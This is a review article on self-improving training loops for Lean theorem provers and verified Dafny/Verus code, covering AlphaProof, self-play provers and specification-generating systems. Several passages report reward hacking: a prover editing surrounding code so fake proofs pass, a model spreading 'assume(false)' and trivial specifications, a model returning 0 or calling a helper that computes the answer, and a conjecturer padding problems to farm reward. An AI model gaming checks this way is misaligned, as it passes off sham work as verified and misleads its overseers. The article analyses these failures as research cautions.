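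By 2024, expert iteration was running on a much larger scale and had begun to stall. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used more than 20,000 CPU-days on LeanWorkbook, a large set of problems that language models had translated into Lean, and proved about 13 percent of it. Dong and Ma (2025) point out in *STP* that 98.5 percent of the computing in that project produced no proof. The easy statements are proved first, and the number of attempts needed for each further proof then grows exponentially. After a few cycles there is hardly any new data to train on, so the growth ratio falls well below 1.

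More search at test time still helped that project's prover, which solved 58.5 percent of miniF2F with its smallest reported search budget and 65.9 percent with 64 times that budget.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is one of the largest experiments of this kind. The team first trained a 3-billion-parameter network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. They then fine-tuned it on some 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a stage in a human-written proof with the next tactic. The network could therefore imitate human Lean proofs before the loop began.

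The loop also needed an outside supply of problems, because a prover needs a different starting point for every theorem, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. Hubert and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about 1 million problems written in ordinary language into roughly 80 million formal statements. They didn't require the translations to be faithful, since the prover could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement.

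The system randomly assigns AlphaProof to look for either a proof or a disproof of each statement. The network takes what remains to be proved as input and outputs several tactics and an estimate of how many more steps the proof will take. A search program uses those estimates to decide which partial proofs to extend. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits the goal into parts, the search has to prove all of them, but only the longest part counts toward the score. If the parts take three and seven tactics, the score from the split onward is −7. AlphaProof uses the longest part instead of the sum because this encourages the agent to divide problems evenly.

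Lean checks the results, and the network trains on both proofs and disproofs. Without the disproofs, it would waste attempts on false statements in every cycle.

The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. Over the run, AlphaProof settled more and more of its 80 million statements, until only a fraction remained undecided. Its scores on unseen competition problems also rose while search was held at 4,000 simulations per problem, so these gains came from training. However, the statements it trained on depended on a million human problems and a capable translator.

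Training also reduced the need for search. The final version solved about 30 percent of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 simulations each, while earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more. This result is hard to reconcile with the sceptical view of reinforcement learning, that the original model should catch up given enough attempts.

At test time, AlphaProof can use extra compute to search for longer or to train again on a single problem. For this extra training, a language model writes many variants of that problem, such as simplifications and generalizations, and AlphaProof runs its reinforcement learning loop on them. The table shows the share of problems it solved with different amounts of compute. The IMO set leaves out geometry, and the Putnam set contains problems from even-numbered years that the team had held back.

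| Computing per problem | miniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing AlphaProof's computing time per problem from two minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, adds 10.5 points on the IMO problems. The largest budget uses 1,000 times more computing again and adds another 14.6 points. At that budget, 160 problems would take as much computing as the whole main training run. A large part of AlphaProof's best score on hard problems therefore comes from the computing used on each problem, rather than from what it had already learned in the main loop.

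AlphaProof's best-known result, from the 2024 IMO, also relied on more than the training loop. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest in the competition, after two to three days of training on variants of each. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems. On past IMO problems, even with training on variants, it solved 20 percent in combinatorics and 76 percent in number theory.

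AlphaProof provides good evidence that a checker-based loop can produce large gains on new problems, but weaker evidence that such a loop can sustain itself. By the end of training, AlphaProof had proved or disproved most of its training statements, so further progress would have needed new and harder ones. Hubert and colleagues also note that competition problems draw on a fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematics keeps adding new ones.

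### Open provers

Several groups have released provers for anyone to download, which makes it easier to compare generations. DeepSeek's Prover-V1.5, with 7 billion parameters, solved 50.4 percent of miniF2F with 128 attempts per problem before its final stage of reinforcement learning and 51.6 percent after it. DeepSeek then redesigned the training around breaking problems into smaller goals, and the version of Prover-V2 of the same size solved 75.6 percent with only 32 attempts. The final stage of V1.5 therefore added about one point, and the new generation added about 24. This comparison somewhat understates the loop's effect, because V1.5 had already trained on proofs from expert iteration before that final stage.

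The first Goedel-Prover was closer to plain expert iteration. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), Goedel-Prover's developers translated many problems into formal statements and then trained a series of provers. Each prover learned from the proofs earlier ones had found, then attempted new problems. Goedel-Prover-V2 added self-correction, in which the prover revises a failed proof. With 32 attempts, this raised the larger V2 model's miniF2F score from 88.1 to 90.4 percent. Without self-correction, the model needed 8,192 attempts to reach 92.2 percent.

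A more ambitious loop improves several skills together. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a team at the Chinese company Meituan describes a 560-billion-parameter model that learned from three specialists:

- a formalizer, which translates ordinary problems into Lean
- a sketcher, which reduces a theorem to smaller lemmas and leaves those unproved
- a prover, which writes full proofs or fills in the lemmas.

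For each problem, the formalizer produces several statements, and the team keeps those that compile and that a language model judges faithful to the original. The prover then tries to write a whole proof. If that fails, it tries again using Lean's error messages, and if that also fails, the sketcher divides the theorem into smaller parts. Successful outputs from every stage become training data. Unsolved problems remain available for later cycles, while the team removes those that the model solves on every attempt in two consecutive cycles. In principle, a better formalizer supplies more statements, a better sketcher makes them easier to prove, and a better prover proves more of them.

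The team repeated this process several times, starting from a strong general model. Its benchmark results compare the finished prover with others, so they don't isolate the effect of an extra cycle. They do show how much depends on the way developers use the same trained model:

| Method at test time | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs, 32 attempts | 84.4% | 4.9% |
| Whole proofs with Lean's feedback, 32 attempts | 90.2% | 10.4% |
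| Sketches with Lean's feedback, 32 attempts | 93.9% | 28.9% |
| Sketches and tree search, 72 attempts (miniF2F) or 118 (PutnamBench) | 97.1% | 41.5% |

The model did slightly worse than the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 when it had to write whole proofs without feedback. The model's advantage came from revising proofs and dividing problems into lemmas. The loop trained it to do both, but the headline score of 41.5 percent reflects both this training and a much more elaborate procedure at test time.

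The formalizer's results also call for caution. With tool feedback and eight attempts, it produced an acceptable statement for 98 to 100 percent of the problems on most benchmarks. A statement counted as acceptable if it compiled and a language model judged it faithful, the same two tests used to select the training data. Training may therefore have taught the formalizer to satisfy this judge, including where the judge is wrong.

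The loop also produced a large false gain. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of accepted proofs rose sharply. The training system checked that each proof compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but it let the model edit the surrounding code, where extra commands and definitions could make a fake proof pass. By step 100, 97.9 percent of the model's proofs compiled, but only 27.9 percent survived a stricter check. The team repaired the reward and restarted from step 80. At step 96 of the repaired run, fewer proofs compiled (69.8 percent), but more survived the stricter check (48.7 percent). A rising pass rate in training is therefore not reliable evidence of progress unless someone examines how the proofs pass.

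The older benchmarks leave little room for further progress. On miniF2F, AlphaProof and ByteDance's Seed-Prover have both reached 99.6 percent, AlphaProof on a corrected version of the problems, so a high score is now of little use for judging whether one prover is better than another. PutnamBench remained difficult for longer. In early 2025 a leading open prover could solve only eight of its 644 problems, but Seed-Prover 1.5 reached 87.9 percent within a year. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* lists the computing behind Seed-Prover's scores as unknown, so outsiders can't tell how much came from training and how much from search.

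Expert iteration can also improve existing proofs. ProofOptimizer uses it to shorten Lean proofs by training a model on the rewrites that Lean accepts. Shortening proofs adds no new theorems, so it can't replace a supply of new problems.

### Learning from failed attempts

Expert iteration discards most of its proof attempts, because nearly every attempt at a hard statement fails. Researchers have started looking for ways to learn from these failures.

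*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) assigns rewards based on where Lean reports the first error in a proof. Tactics before that error get one reward, and everything from the error on gets another. This partly answers Achim's complaint that Lean gives no sign of whether a failed attempt was getting close. But a valid tactic may not bring the proof any closer to completion, so the number of valid steps is only a rough measure of progress.

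The gains were small. Kim and Yun started from two 7-billion-parameter provers and gave each one 64 attempts per problem. One improved from 56.7 to 59.2 percent on miniF2F but stayed at 19 percent on ProofNet. The other improved from 57.2 to 57.8 percent on miniF2F and from 17.7 to 18.5 percent on ProofNet. Their method usually beat reinforcement learning that used only a pass-or-fail reward, so the extra information seems to help a little.

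Another approach is to teach the prover to repair its mistakes. Li, Tian and Wang (2026) noticed in *Compile to Compress* that failed proofs produce surprisingly few kinds of error. On miniF2F, three error messages accounted for 52 percent of one prover's errors. A repair learned on one theorem may therefore work on many others.

To build their first training set, they paired a failed proof with a successful proof of the same theorem and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet explain how to turn the failed proof into the successful one. They trained the prover on these examples and then ran expert iteration on the prover's own repairs. The second stage matters because a better prover makes different mistakes, which the original examples don't cover.

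Results on PutnamBench suggest that repair might be worthwhile because more samples of the same kind can stop helping. Without this training, one 8-billion-parameter prover solved ten problems with 64 attempts at each, and still only ten with 256. Li and colleagues report that their method gave the best published PutnamBench results for models of about 8 and 32 billion parameters at similar budgets. Some of the improvement may come from Claude's explanations, which bring knowledge from a stronger model into the loop.

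Both methods need attempts that make at least some progress. Simon, Eble and Radons (2026), in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, propose a loop for problems on which the model makes none. The model is given a finished solution, works out the idea behind it, and then trains to produce that idea from the problem alone. The researchers have written the software for Lean but have not yet tested whether it works. The loop would also need a supply of solved problems that the model cannot solve itself, and a self-sustaining loop is supposed to work without such a supply.

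### Expert iteration and self-play side by side

A model can write problems that it has a better chance of solving, instead of learning from failures on hard ones. Dong and Ma built the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) to do this and compared it with plain expert iteration, giving both methods the same starting points and the same number of attempts. Their comparison is the clearest test of what self-written problems add.

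Self-play in theorem proving differs from self-play in Go. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) notes that most theory about self-play concerns opponents, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A prover and a conjecturer have separate jobs and cooperate. No opponent penalizes the conjecturer for writing pointless problems, so developers have to design a reward that discourages such problems.

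In STP, one model serves as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer receives a theorem the prover has already proved and a lemma from the proof, and writes a related statement. The prover then makes 32 attempts at each new conjecture and at each unproved statement in the fixed set. There are never more conjectures than unproved statements. Plain expert iteration writes no conjectures, so it makes 64 attempts at each unproved statement to keep the budgets equal.

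The prover trains on its accepted proofs, as usual. The conjecturer trains on earlier conjectures that were hard but provable, meaning the prover succeeded in at least one attempt but no more than a quarter of them. The proof must also use the supplied lemma, and a filter removes inelegant statements. As the prover improves, conjectures that used to qualify become too easy, so the conjecturer has to write harder ones.

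In one example, the conjecturer started from the statement that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. It produced 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1, which is more general and somewhat harder but can be proved with similar techniques. Another conjecture was that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1. This is true but odd, because the remainder is always 0, and Dong and Ma doubt that any person would have put it in a dataset.

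Dong and Ma's comparison shows why expert iteration stalls. In one experiment, they started from Llemma-7b, a general mathematics model, used Isabelle instead of Lean, and generated 300 million proofs over 58 cycles. When the model had proved 11.4 percent of its fixed stock of statements, they examined 2.5 million attempts on the remaining 79,000. Only 131 were correct, about one in 19,000, and training on them had almost no effect. But the model proved at least 47 percent of its own conjectures. When Dong and Ma continued from two checkpoints of the self-play run with plain expert iteration, progress was slower both times.

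STP got its best results in Lean, starting from a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 that had not yet gone through its final reinforcement learning. Over 48 cycles, the system wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs, totaling 51.3 billion tokens. It proved 28.5 percent of the statements in LeanWorkbook, more than double the 13 percent from the earlier expert iteration project. That comparison overstates the benefit of self-play, because the DeepSeek model had already trained on proofs from LeanWorkbook. But STP also did much better than expert iteration starting from the same model.

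The table compares the finished models on problems outside LeanWorkbook:

| Model | miniF2F, 128 attempts | miniF2F, 3,200 attempts | ProofNet, 128 attempts | ProofNet, 3,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.4% | 53.3% | 15.9% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 54.9% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| STP, 24 cycles, LeanWorkbook only | 57.2% | 61.1% | 18.0% | 23.1% |
| STP, 48 cycles, with extra human problems | 61.2% | 65.0% | 19.5% | 23.9% |

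On miniF2F, self-play helped far more than extra attempts. DeepSeek's own version solved 60.2 percent of the problems with 102,400 attempts at each, which is fewer than STP solved with 128. On ProofNet, self-play helped much less, and making 25 times as many attempts improved the results more than the training did. LeanWorkbook is probably closer to miniF2F's competition problems than to ProofNet's college mathematics, which would explain the difference.

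The last two rows differ in their stock of problems as well as in the number of cycles. The longer run added the practice halves of miniF2F and ProofNet, so its extra four points on miniF2F come partly from human-written problems that closely resemble the test. At the end, Dong and Ma measured the value of the conjectures more directly by retraining the model with and without the proofs of its own conjectures. Including them added two to three points. The conjectures had also helped indirectly, by making the prover good enough to prove more of the original stock.

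Even a perfect prover could not have proved all of LeanWorkbook. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the statements that remained unproved and found that 13 were unprovable, often because the original problem had left out an assumption. From this sample they estimated the highest possible score at between 39 and 69 percent. The middle of that range is about 54 percent, so STP may have proved around half of the provable statements. A plateau can therefore result from unprovable statements as well as a weak prover. Spending more compute on false statements yields nothing unless the loop also looks for disproofs, as AlphaProof does.

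### How self-play stalls

Dong and Ma hoped for an algorithm that could improve indefinitely without more data. STP delayed the plateau, but *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that its conjectures cluster on a few topics even when the starting theorems are varied, and that the changing mix of data makes training unstable. Dong and Ma had anticipated some of these problems. They removed duplicates, limited how often the same lemma could appear, and periodically retrained from the base model on all the accepted proofs so that the prover wouldn't lose older skills.

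*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, is the most thorough study of longer runs. The group tried to solve as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 formal problems. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning in Lean, and ran about 200 cycles with eight attempts at each problem per cycle. The main run generated more than 6 billion tokens.

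Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), changes the conjecturer's job. For every unsolved problem, the conjecturer writes a simpler problem that should help with it. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores the new problem for relevance and clarity. If s is the share of the prover's attempts that succeed and g is the Guide's score, the conjecturer's reward is:

```text
reward = (1 − s) × g    if s > 0 and the problem is not among the easiest 30%
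reward = 0              otherwise
```

A problem gets 7/8 of the Guide's score if the prover solves it once in eight attempts, half if the prover solves it four times, and zero if the prover never solves it.

To see what each part contributed, Bailey and colleagues removed them one at a time. Without the Guide, the conjecturer earned high rewards with useless problems. It wrote long conclusions that joined many claims with "or", which can be awkward to prove without involving any interesting mathematics. Fewer than 10 percent of the original problems had such conclusions, but by the end more than 80 percent of the generated problems did, and the generated problems had grown to almost ten times the average length of the originals. The prover solved fewer of the original problems than it did with the Guide, even though it had more hard but solvable problems to train on.

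When the conjecturer also lost access to the unsolved problems, self-play gave no benefit over ordinary reinforcement learning. It still produced many true statements of suitable difficulty, with correct proofs, so the amount of verified data would have grown steadily. But these statements didn't help the prover solve anything on the list.

Another version kept the conjecturer fixed while the prover trained, which is how AlphaProof handles variants at test time. The problems stayed reasonable, but the prover soon mastered everything the conjecturer tended to write. The number of problems worth training on fell during the run, so the growth ratio was below 1. This version still did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but worse than either version in which the conjecturer kept learning from the prover's results on targeted problems.

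The prover can also cause a stall. When it was trained with CISPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, its answers quickly lost their variety, and it solved most problems either every time or never. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and self-play did no better than CISPO alone. A different training rule, which used only problems that the prover solved at most half the time, kept enough variety for both roles to improve. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed in single models can therefore also shut down the supply of new problems.

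The full method performed best. After 8 million generated outputs, it had solved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. After 6.3 million, its total had already exceeded what DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover, a model almost 100 times larger, could solve in four attempts. But the smaller model had about 1,600 attempts at each problem over 200 cycles and was training on those same problems. The result therefore shows that long self-play can solve more problems on a particular list, but doesn't show that the smaller model had become better at mathematics than the larger one.

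Bailey and colleagues also estimated where each version would level off. They fitted this curve to the share of problems solved after C generated outputs:

```text
solved(C) = start + (A − start) / (1 + (M/C)^B)
```

A is the limit, B controls how quickly the system approaches it, and M is the point where the system has made half of its eventual gain. The estimated limit was 67.1 percent for the full method and 65.5 percent without the Guide. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a limit about 7 percent lower than the full method. The estimates moved by around 1 point when the team dropped half the data, so the Guide's effect on the limit is fairly small and somewhat uncertain.

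If the fitted curve is right, about a third of the problems would remain unsolved however long the system ran. The fit can't prove that this limit exists, because any curve of this shape has one. Some of the unsolved problems may also be unprovable, since the team relied on another language model to filter out faulty ones. But the gains clearly slowed over an unusually long run with an exact checker, which suggests that self-play lets the system solve more problems before progress levels off but doesn't stop it from levelling off.

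The improvement also relied on human judgment. To write the Guide's instructions, the researchers did a long trial run, read the problems it produced, identified their flaws and told the Guide to mark down problems with those flaws. The Guide itself is not trained, and Bailey and colleagues expect this to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the kind of practice problem that helps will change as the prover improves. They suggest training the Guide too, by rewarding it for choosing practice problems that soon lead to a proof of the original problem.

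## Experiments with verified code

Training loops for verified code resemble those for mathematics, but the model has more to write and fewer examples to learn from. Besides the proof, a person or a model has to write the specification and the program, and a mistake in the specification can make the proof worthless. Dafny, one of the main languages for this work, is over a decade old, yet Kempner Institute researchers report that the largest public set of Dafny programs before theirs had fewer than 800 files.

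### What a training item contains

A complete training item has four parts: a description in ordinary language, a specification, a program and a proof. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that removes the element at position k from an array. The specification's precondition is that k lies inside the array. Its postcondition is that the result is one element shorter, with everything before k unchanged and everything after it moved one place to the left. The program is a single line of Lean. The proof shows that the program meets the postcondition for every array and every position that the precondition allows. Developers can turn one item into several exercises by hiding different parts, such as only the proof or both the program and the proof.

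Lean, Dafny and Verus differ mainly in how much of the proof the author has to write. In Lean, the author supplies the argument, with help from tactics, and the kernel checks it. Dafny and Verus convert the program and its specification into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, which searches for a proof. When the solver can't find one, the author adds hints, often a loop invariant, which is a fact that holds at the start of every pass through a loop. Dafny is its own language, while Verus checks programs written in Rust, a mainstream language, and also requires proof that arithmetic never overflows.

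The automation saves work but has drawbacks for training. An SMT solver can fail on a correct program, so a rejection doesn't show that the program is wrong. Ye and colleagues add that such solvers are black boxes, which makes failures hard to diagnose, whereas Lean displays what is left to prove after each step. Dafny and Verus users must also trust the solver and the software that produces the formulas, which together are far larger than Lean's kernel. All three languages let programmers skip part of a proof while they work on it, so a training system has to block the commands that do this.

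### A wrong program that passes

The function below is supposed to return the largest number in a list. It is adapted from an example by Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, with half of their specification missing:

```rust
fn largest(list: &Vec<i32>) -> (result: i32)
    requires list.len() != 0,
    ensures forall|k: int| 0 <= k < list.len() ==> result >= list[k],
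{
    i32::MAX
}
```

The `requires` line gives the precondition that the list isn't empty. The `ensures` line gives the postcondition that no element is larger than the result. The program ignores the list and returns the largest number that fits in 32 bits, 2,147,483,647. No element can exceed that, so the program satisfies its specification for every possible list, but it returns the wrong answer for almost all of them, including [3, 8, 5].

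The repair is to require that the result is also a member of the list:

```rust
    ensures
        forall|k: int| 0 <= k < list.len() ==> result >= list[k],
        exists|k: int| 0 <= k < list.len() && result == list[k],
```

For [3, 8, 5], only 8 now meets both conditions. Membership alone wouldn't be enough either, because a program that always returned the first element would pass. The precondition is also needed because an empty list has no largest element, so no program could meet the full specification for it.

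A correct program goes through the list and stores the largest number so far. It needs two loop invariants: no element seen so far is larger than the stored number, and the stored number is one of those elements. The SMT solver checks that both are true before the loop starts, that each pass keeps them true, and that they imply the postcondition when the loop ends.

With the weaker specification, a training loop would count the constant program as a success and train the next model on it. The constant program is also much easier to write than the one with a loop, so the model would probably find it first.

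### Starting with almost no examples

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) generates Rust code verified with Verus. Fewer than ten public repositories used Verus when the project began, so the system started from programs written in Dafny, another verification language. Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model from Meta, translated 562 Dafny programs into Verus, with 256 attempts at each. If every attempt at a program failed, the system took the translations with valid syntax and searched for repairs, using Verus's error messages to decide which repairs to pursue. It then added successful translations and repairs to the model's prompt as examples for the next round.

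The model's weights never changed, so AlphaVerus builds on its earlier results by adding to a collection of examples. By the end it had translated 247 of the 562 programs. The team then tested the model on short programming exercises from two standard sets, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers had written Verus specifications. The model had to write both the program and the proof. With 256 attempts per problem, Llama solved 11.8 percent of the HumanEval problems using ordinary prompts, 27.1 percent using the collected examples, and 32.9 percent using both the examples and the repair search. The same examples also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger model that was not used to collect them, from 27.1 to 37.7 percent.

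The number of translated programs rose in every round. On HumanEval, the share of problems solved within 32 attempts also kept rising, but the share solved within 256 attempts leveled off. The later rounds thus seem to have made existing abilities more reliable without adding many new ones, much as reinforcement learning did in the experiments by Yue and colleagues.

### Self-play with specifications

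Wilf and colleagues built a self-play loop on this work. They started with 274 specifications from the AlphaVerus translations and a much smaller 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. In each round, the model makes ten attempts at every specification, and Verus checks them. The team then trains a fresh copy of the original model on the accepted programs, with at most one per specification. They chose this form of expert iteration partly because a method that penalizes failures could also penalize correct programs that Verus can't prove.

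The system's second role, the proposer, writes new specifications. Its prompt contains a request for a specification at a given difficulty level and 12 existing ones, each labeled from "easy" to "impossible" according to how often the current model solves it. The labels change as the model improves, so the proposer needs no training of its own. Training used no human-written solutions.

The table shows the share of problems solved in one attempt by the full system, by versions with one part removed, and by plain expert iteration. Dafny2Verus is the starting set, so its scores are for specifications the model practiced on. The other two sets were held out.

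| Version | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full self-play | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| No verification of solutions | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| No difficulty labels | 60.2% | 23.0% | 13.8% |
| Same example specifications every round | 55.0% | 20.3% | 14.3% |
| Expert iteration, no new specifications | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |

Verification makes by far the largest difference. Without it, the model trains on everything it writes and ends up no better than if it had never seen a new specification. The difficulty labels matter much less. Removing them lowers the average score by a relative 5.6 percent, and three of the nine measured drops were not statistically significant. This is partly because the proposer has only loose control over difficulty. When asked for "easy" problems, it wrote ones the model solved in 55 percent of attempts, compared with 36 percent for "hard"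 ones.

Increasing the number of new specifications per round from 4,000 to 32,000 also raised the Dafny2Verus score from 59.5 to 74.3 percent. The growth was roughly logarithmic, at about five points per doubling. On HumanEval, the same increase barely changed the score when the starting specifications came from Dafny2Verus (14.4 percent before, 14.3 percent after). The proposer writes variations on what is in its prompt, so more of them may not cover what another test requires.

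The experiment most relevant to the flywheel varied the number of rounds while keeping the total number of new specifications at 1,000. The model solved 21.0 percent of Dafny2Verus when it got them all at once and 42.3 percent when it got 200 in each of five rounds. With 4,000 specifications, using more rounds raised the score from 28.0 to 46.9 percent. This is good evidence that repeating the loop helps, although some of the gain probably comes from extra computation, since the model retries all the earlier specifications in each round.

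The training signal is "non-exploitable", as Wilf and colleagues call it, only relative to the specifications. Before the model attempts a new specification, Verus checks it with a stub in place of the program. This check removes specifications with invalid syntax, about half of the total, but it can't detect ones as loose as the one that accepted 2,147,483,647. The scores on MBPP and HumanEval are reassuring because the proposer didn't write the specifications in those benchmarks.

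One way to avoid loose specifications is to use an existing program as the specification. In *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification*, Poon and Miceli Barone trained a generator and an evaluator on whether two Haskell programs always behave the same. Each case is settled by either a formal proof that they do or an input on which their outputs differ. The evaluator gained up to 13.3 points on EquiBench, a separate test of the same skill. But this trains models to compare programs, and a model that builds new software from a description still needs a specification.

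### Keeping the programs varied

Self-play tends to settle on a few topics in both mathematics and code. When Wilf and colleagues gave the proposer the same examples every round, only 29 percent of its specifications were unique, compared with 45 percent when the examples changed. The full system produced more than twice as many different solvable problems to train on.

Formal Disco, a system from the Kempner Institute, was designed with variety as a goal in itself. It has generated more than 100,000 verified programs in Dafny, Verus and Frama-C, a tool for verifying C programs. Language models do three jobs in it. An initiator writes a small program with a specification and proof, a fixer repairs programs that fail, and an extender adds to programs that pass. Dividing the work this way also produced longer Dafny programs, averaging 268 lines, compared with 85 when a single model had to write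 a whole program at once with up to three repairs.

Much of the variety in the programs comes from text given to the initiator. For each new program, it gets the README file of a random GitHub project and up to two excerpts from the language's manual. It can take a theme from the README without building what the README describes, which would usually be too ambitious. Without the READMEs, Claude Opus 4.5 kept returning to textbook exercises such as stacks and list reversal, and the number of different subject words in the code fell from 555 to 151 in samples of 128 programs. The share of attempts that produced a verified program also fell, from 23.0 to 12.8 percent, so the themes apparently made the task easier as well as more varied. Without the manual excerpts, 4 of the 30 tracked language features never appeared.

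The rest of the method decides which successful programs to train on. For any feature of a program, such as its pattern of loops, the team calculates a surprisal:

```text
surprisal = −log₂(share of programs with the same value of that feature)
```

If half of all programs have no loops, a program without loops has a surprisal of 1 bit. If one program in 1,024 has a particular arrangement of nested loops, its surprisal is 10 bits. The average surprisal over a dataset is its entropy, a standard measure of variety. Formal Disco ranks the programs by surprisal on four features: the number of logical annotations, the length of lemmas, the pattern of loops and the length of methods. Each program keeps its best rank of the four, and the next model trains on the top third, so a program can qualify by being unusual in just one respect. If the training loop rewarded only passing the verifier, the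 model could succeed by writing ever simpler programs.

The team first ran the system with Claude models, because open models could barely write these languages. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the results, then trained it further, in rounds, on its own output. By the fifth round, Qwen matched or beat Claude at all three jobs in Dafny and Verus. Entropy rose on nearly every feature, and the longest Dafny method grew from 95 lines in Claude's programs to 154. Human-written Dafny programs remained more varied in the structure of their annotations, which was not one of the four features. Three ablations with Claude models tested the division of labor, the READMEs and the manual excerpts. The ranking rule only picks training examples for Qwen, so those runs don't measure its contribution.

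To find out whether the data was useful, the team trained the original Qwen model to fill in missing parts of the generated programs and tested it on existing benchmarks. In the annotation tasks, the model adds the hints that the SMT solver needs, and in the lemma task it writes a missing proof.

| Task | Original Qwen | After training | Claude Opus 4.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny annotations, 16 attempts | 19.5% | 40.4% | 41.4% |
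| Verus annotations, one attempt | 8.7% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Dafny lemmas, one attempt | 4.5% | 25.5% | 61.6% |
| Dafny lemmas, 32 attempts | 20.7% | 39.8% | |

These are large gains. On lemmas, the trained model did better with one attempt than the original did with 32, which doesn't fit the pattern in which training only makes a model solve more often what it could already solve. But Claude's programs started the process, and Yue and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model widens the range of problems a model can solve. The benchmark results don't separate the effect of Claude's programs from that of the later rounds. The title of the institute's November 2026 post is also misleading in saying that the datasets grew "from scratch", since they grew from Claude's programs.

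### Training on weak specifications

Aggarwal and colleagues showed that a loop can quickly fill with worthless data. AlphaVerus normally has three safeguards: a list of forbidden commands, a model that compares each translation's specification with the original, and a model that tries to satisfy each new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. The team removed them and ran the loop on 100 Dafny programs. At first, a single translation contained `assume(false)`, a debugging command that makes Verus accept anything. That translation became an example for later rounds, and soon the model used the command in every program. When the researchers blocked it, the model used other ways to pass verification, including trivial specifications and an option that permits infinite loops.

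The safeguards don't catch everything, and one of the paper's example translations is wrong. The Dafny original computes a sequence that starts at 0. At step n, it subtracts n if the previous value is greater than n and adds n otherwise, so the sequence begins 0, 1, 3, 6, 2. The Verus translation returns n(n + 1)/2, which gives 0, 1, 3, 6, 10. Because its specification contains the same formula, the proof is valid even though every value from the fifth onward is wrong.

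In these cases the model wrote the bad specifications itself. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a master's thesis at MIT, found that a model can also exploit specifications already in the training set. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on 618 Dafny tasks converted from ordinary programming problems. A verified program earned a reward of 1, and one that compiled but failed verification earned 0.1. Programs that changed the specification or used `assume false` earned nothing. On tasks held out from training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

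Tan then read some of the model's programs and found that many were very short. In one task, about packing cowbells into boxes, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned 0. In another, about the remaining area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. The anti-cheating rules allowed both programs because they satisfied the specifications as written. A milder problem was that the small reward for code that compiled encouraged the model to produce safe templates.

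To clean up the data, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, how well the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution it gave away. About half (1,149) passed. In a new training run on these tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, then fell to 0.097. Comparing this with the first result of 0.581 probably overstates the effect of bad specifications, because the filter also removed sound but very easy tasks.

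Tan next tried a 30-billion-parameter model that could make up to four attempts at each task and received Dafny's error messages after each failure. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 5.4 to 31.1 percent. The thesis abstract gives the improvement as 9.7 to 31.1 percent, but the 9.7 percent figure comes from the earlier run with the smaller model. The model learned to write better first attempts but not to use the error messages to repair failed ones. In a sample of held-out tasks, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt. After a failure in training, the model often submitted an almost empty program.

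Scarce data made all this harder. The filtered set had only 919 training tasks, and many of them were useless to the model at any given time. Tan's method compares several attempts at the same task, so with a pass-or-fail reward it learns something only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If each of K attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a mixture is:

```text
1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K
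```

With eight attempts, this is 99 percent for a task that the model solves half the time, 8 percent for one it solves 1 percent of the time, and less than 1 percent for one it solves once in a thousand attempts. Removing weak specifications made the reward more accurate, but it also removed many of the tasks on which the model sometimes succeeded, so the model received the reward less often. Tan recommends starting with tasks that the model can sometimes solve and moving to harder ones as it improves, which is roughly what the proposer in the self-play experiment tries to do.

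### Verina and its scores

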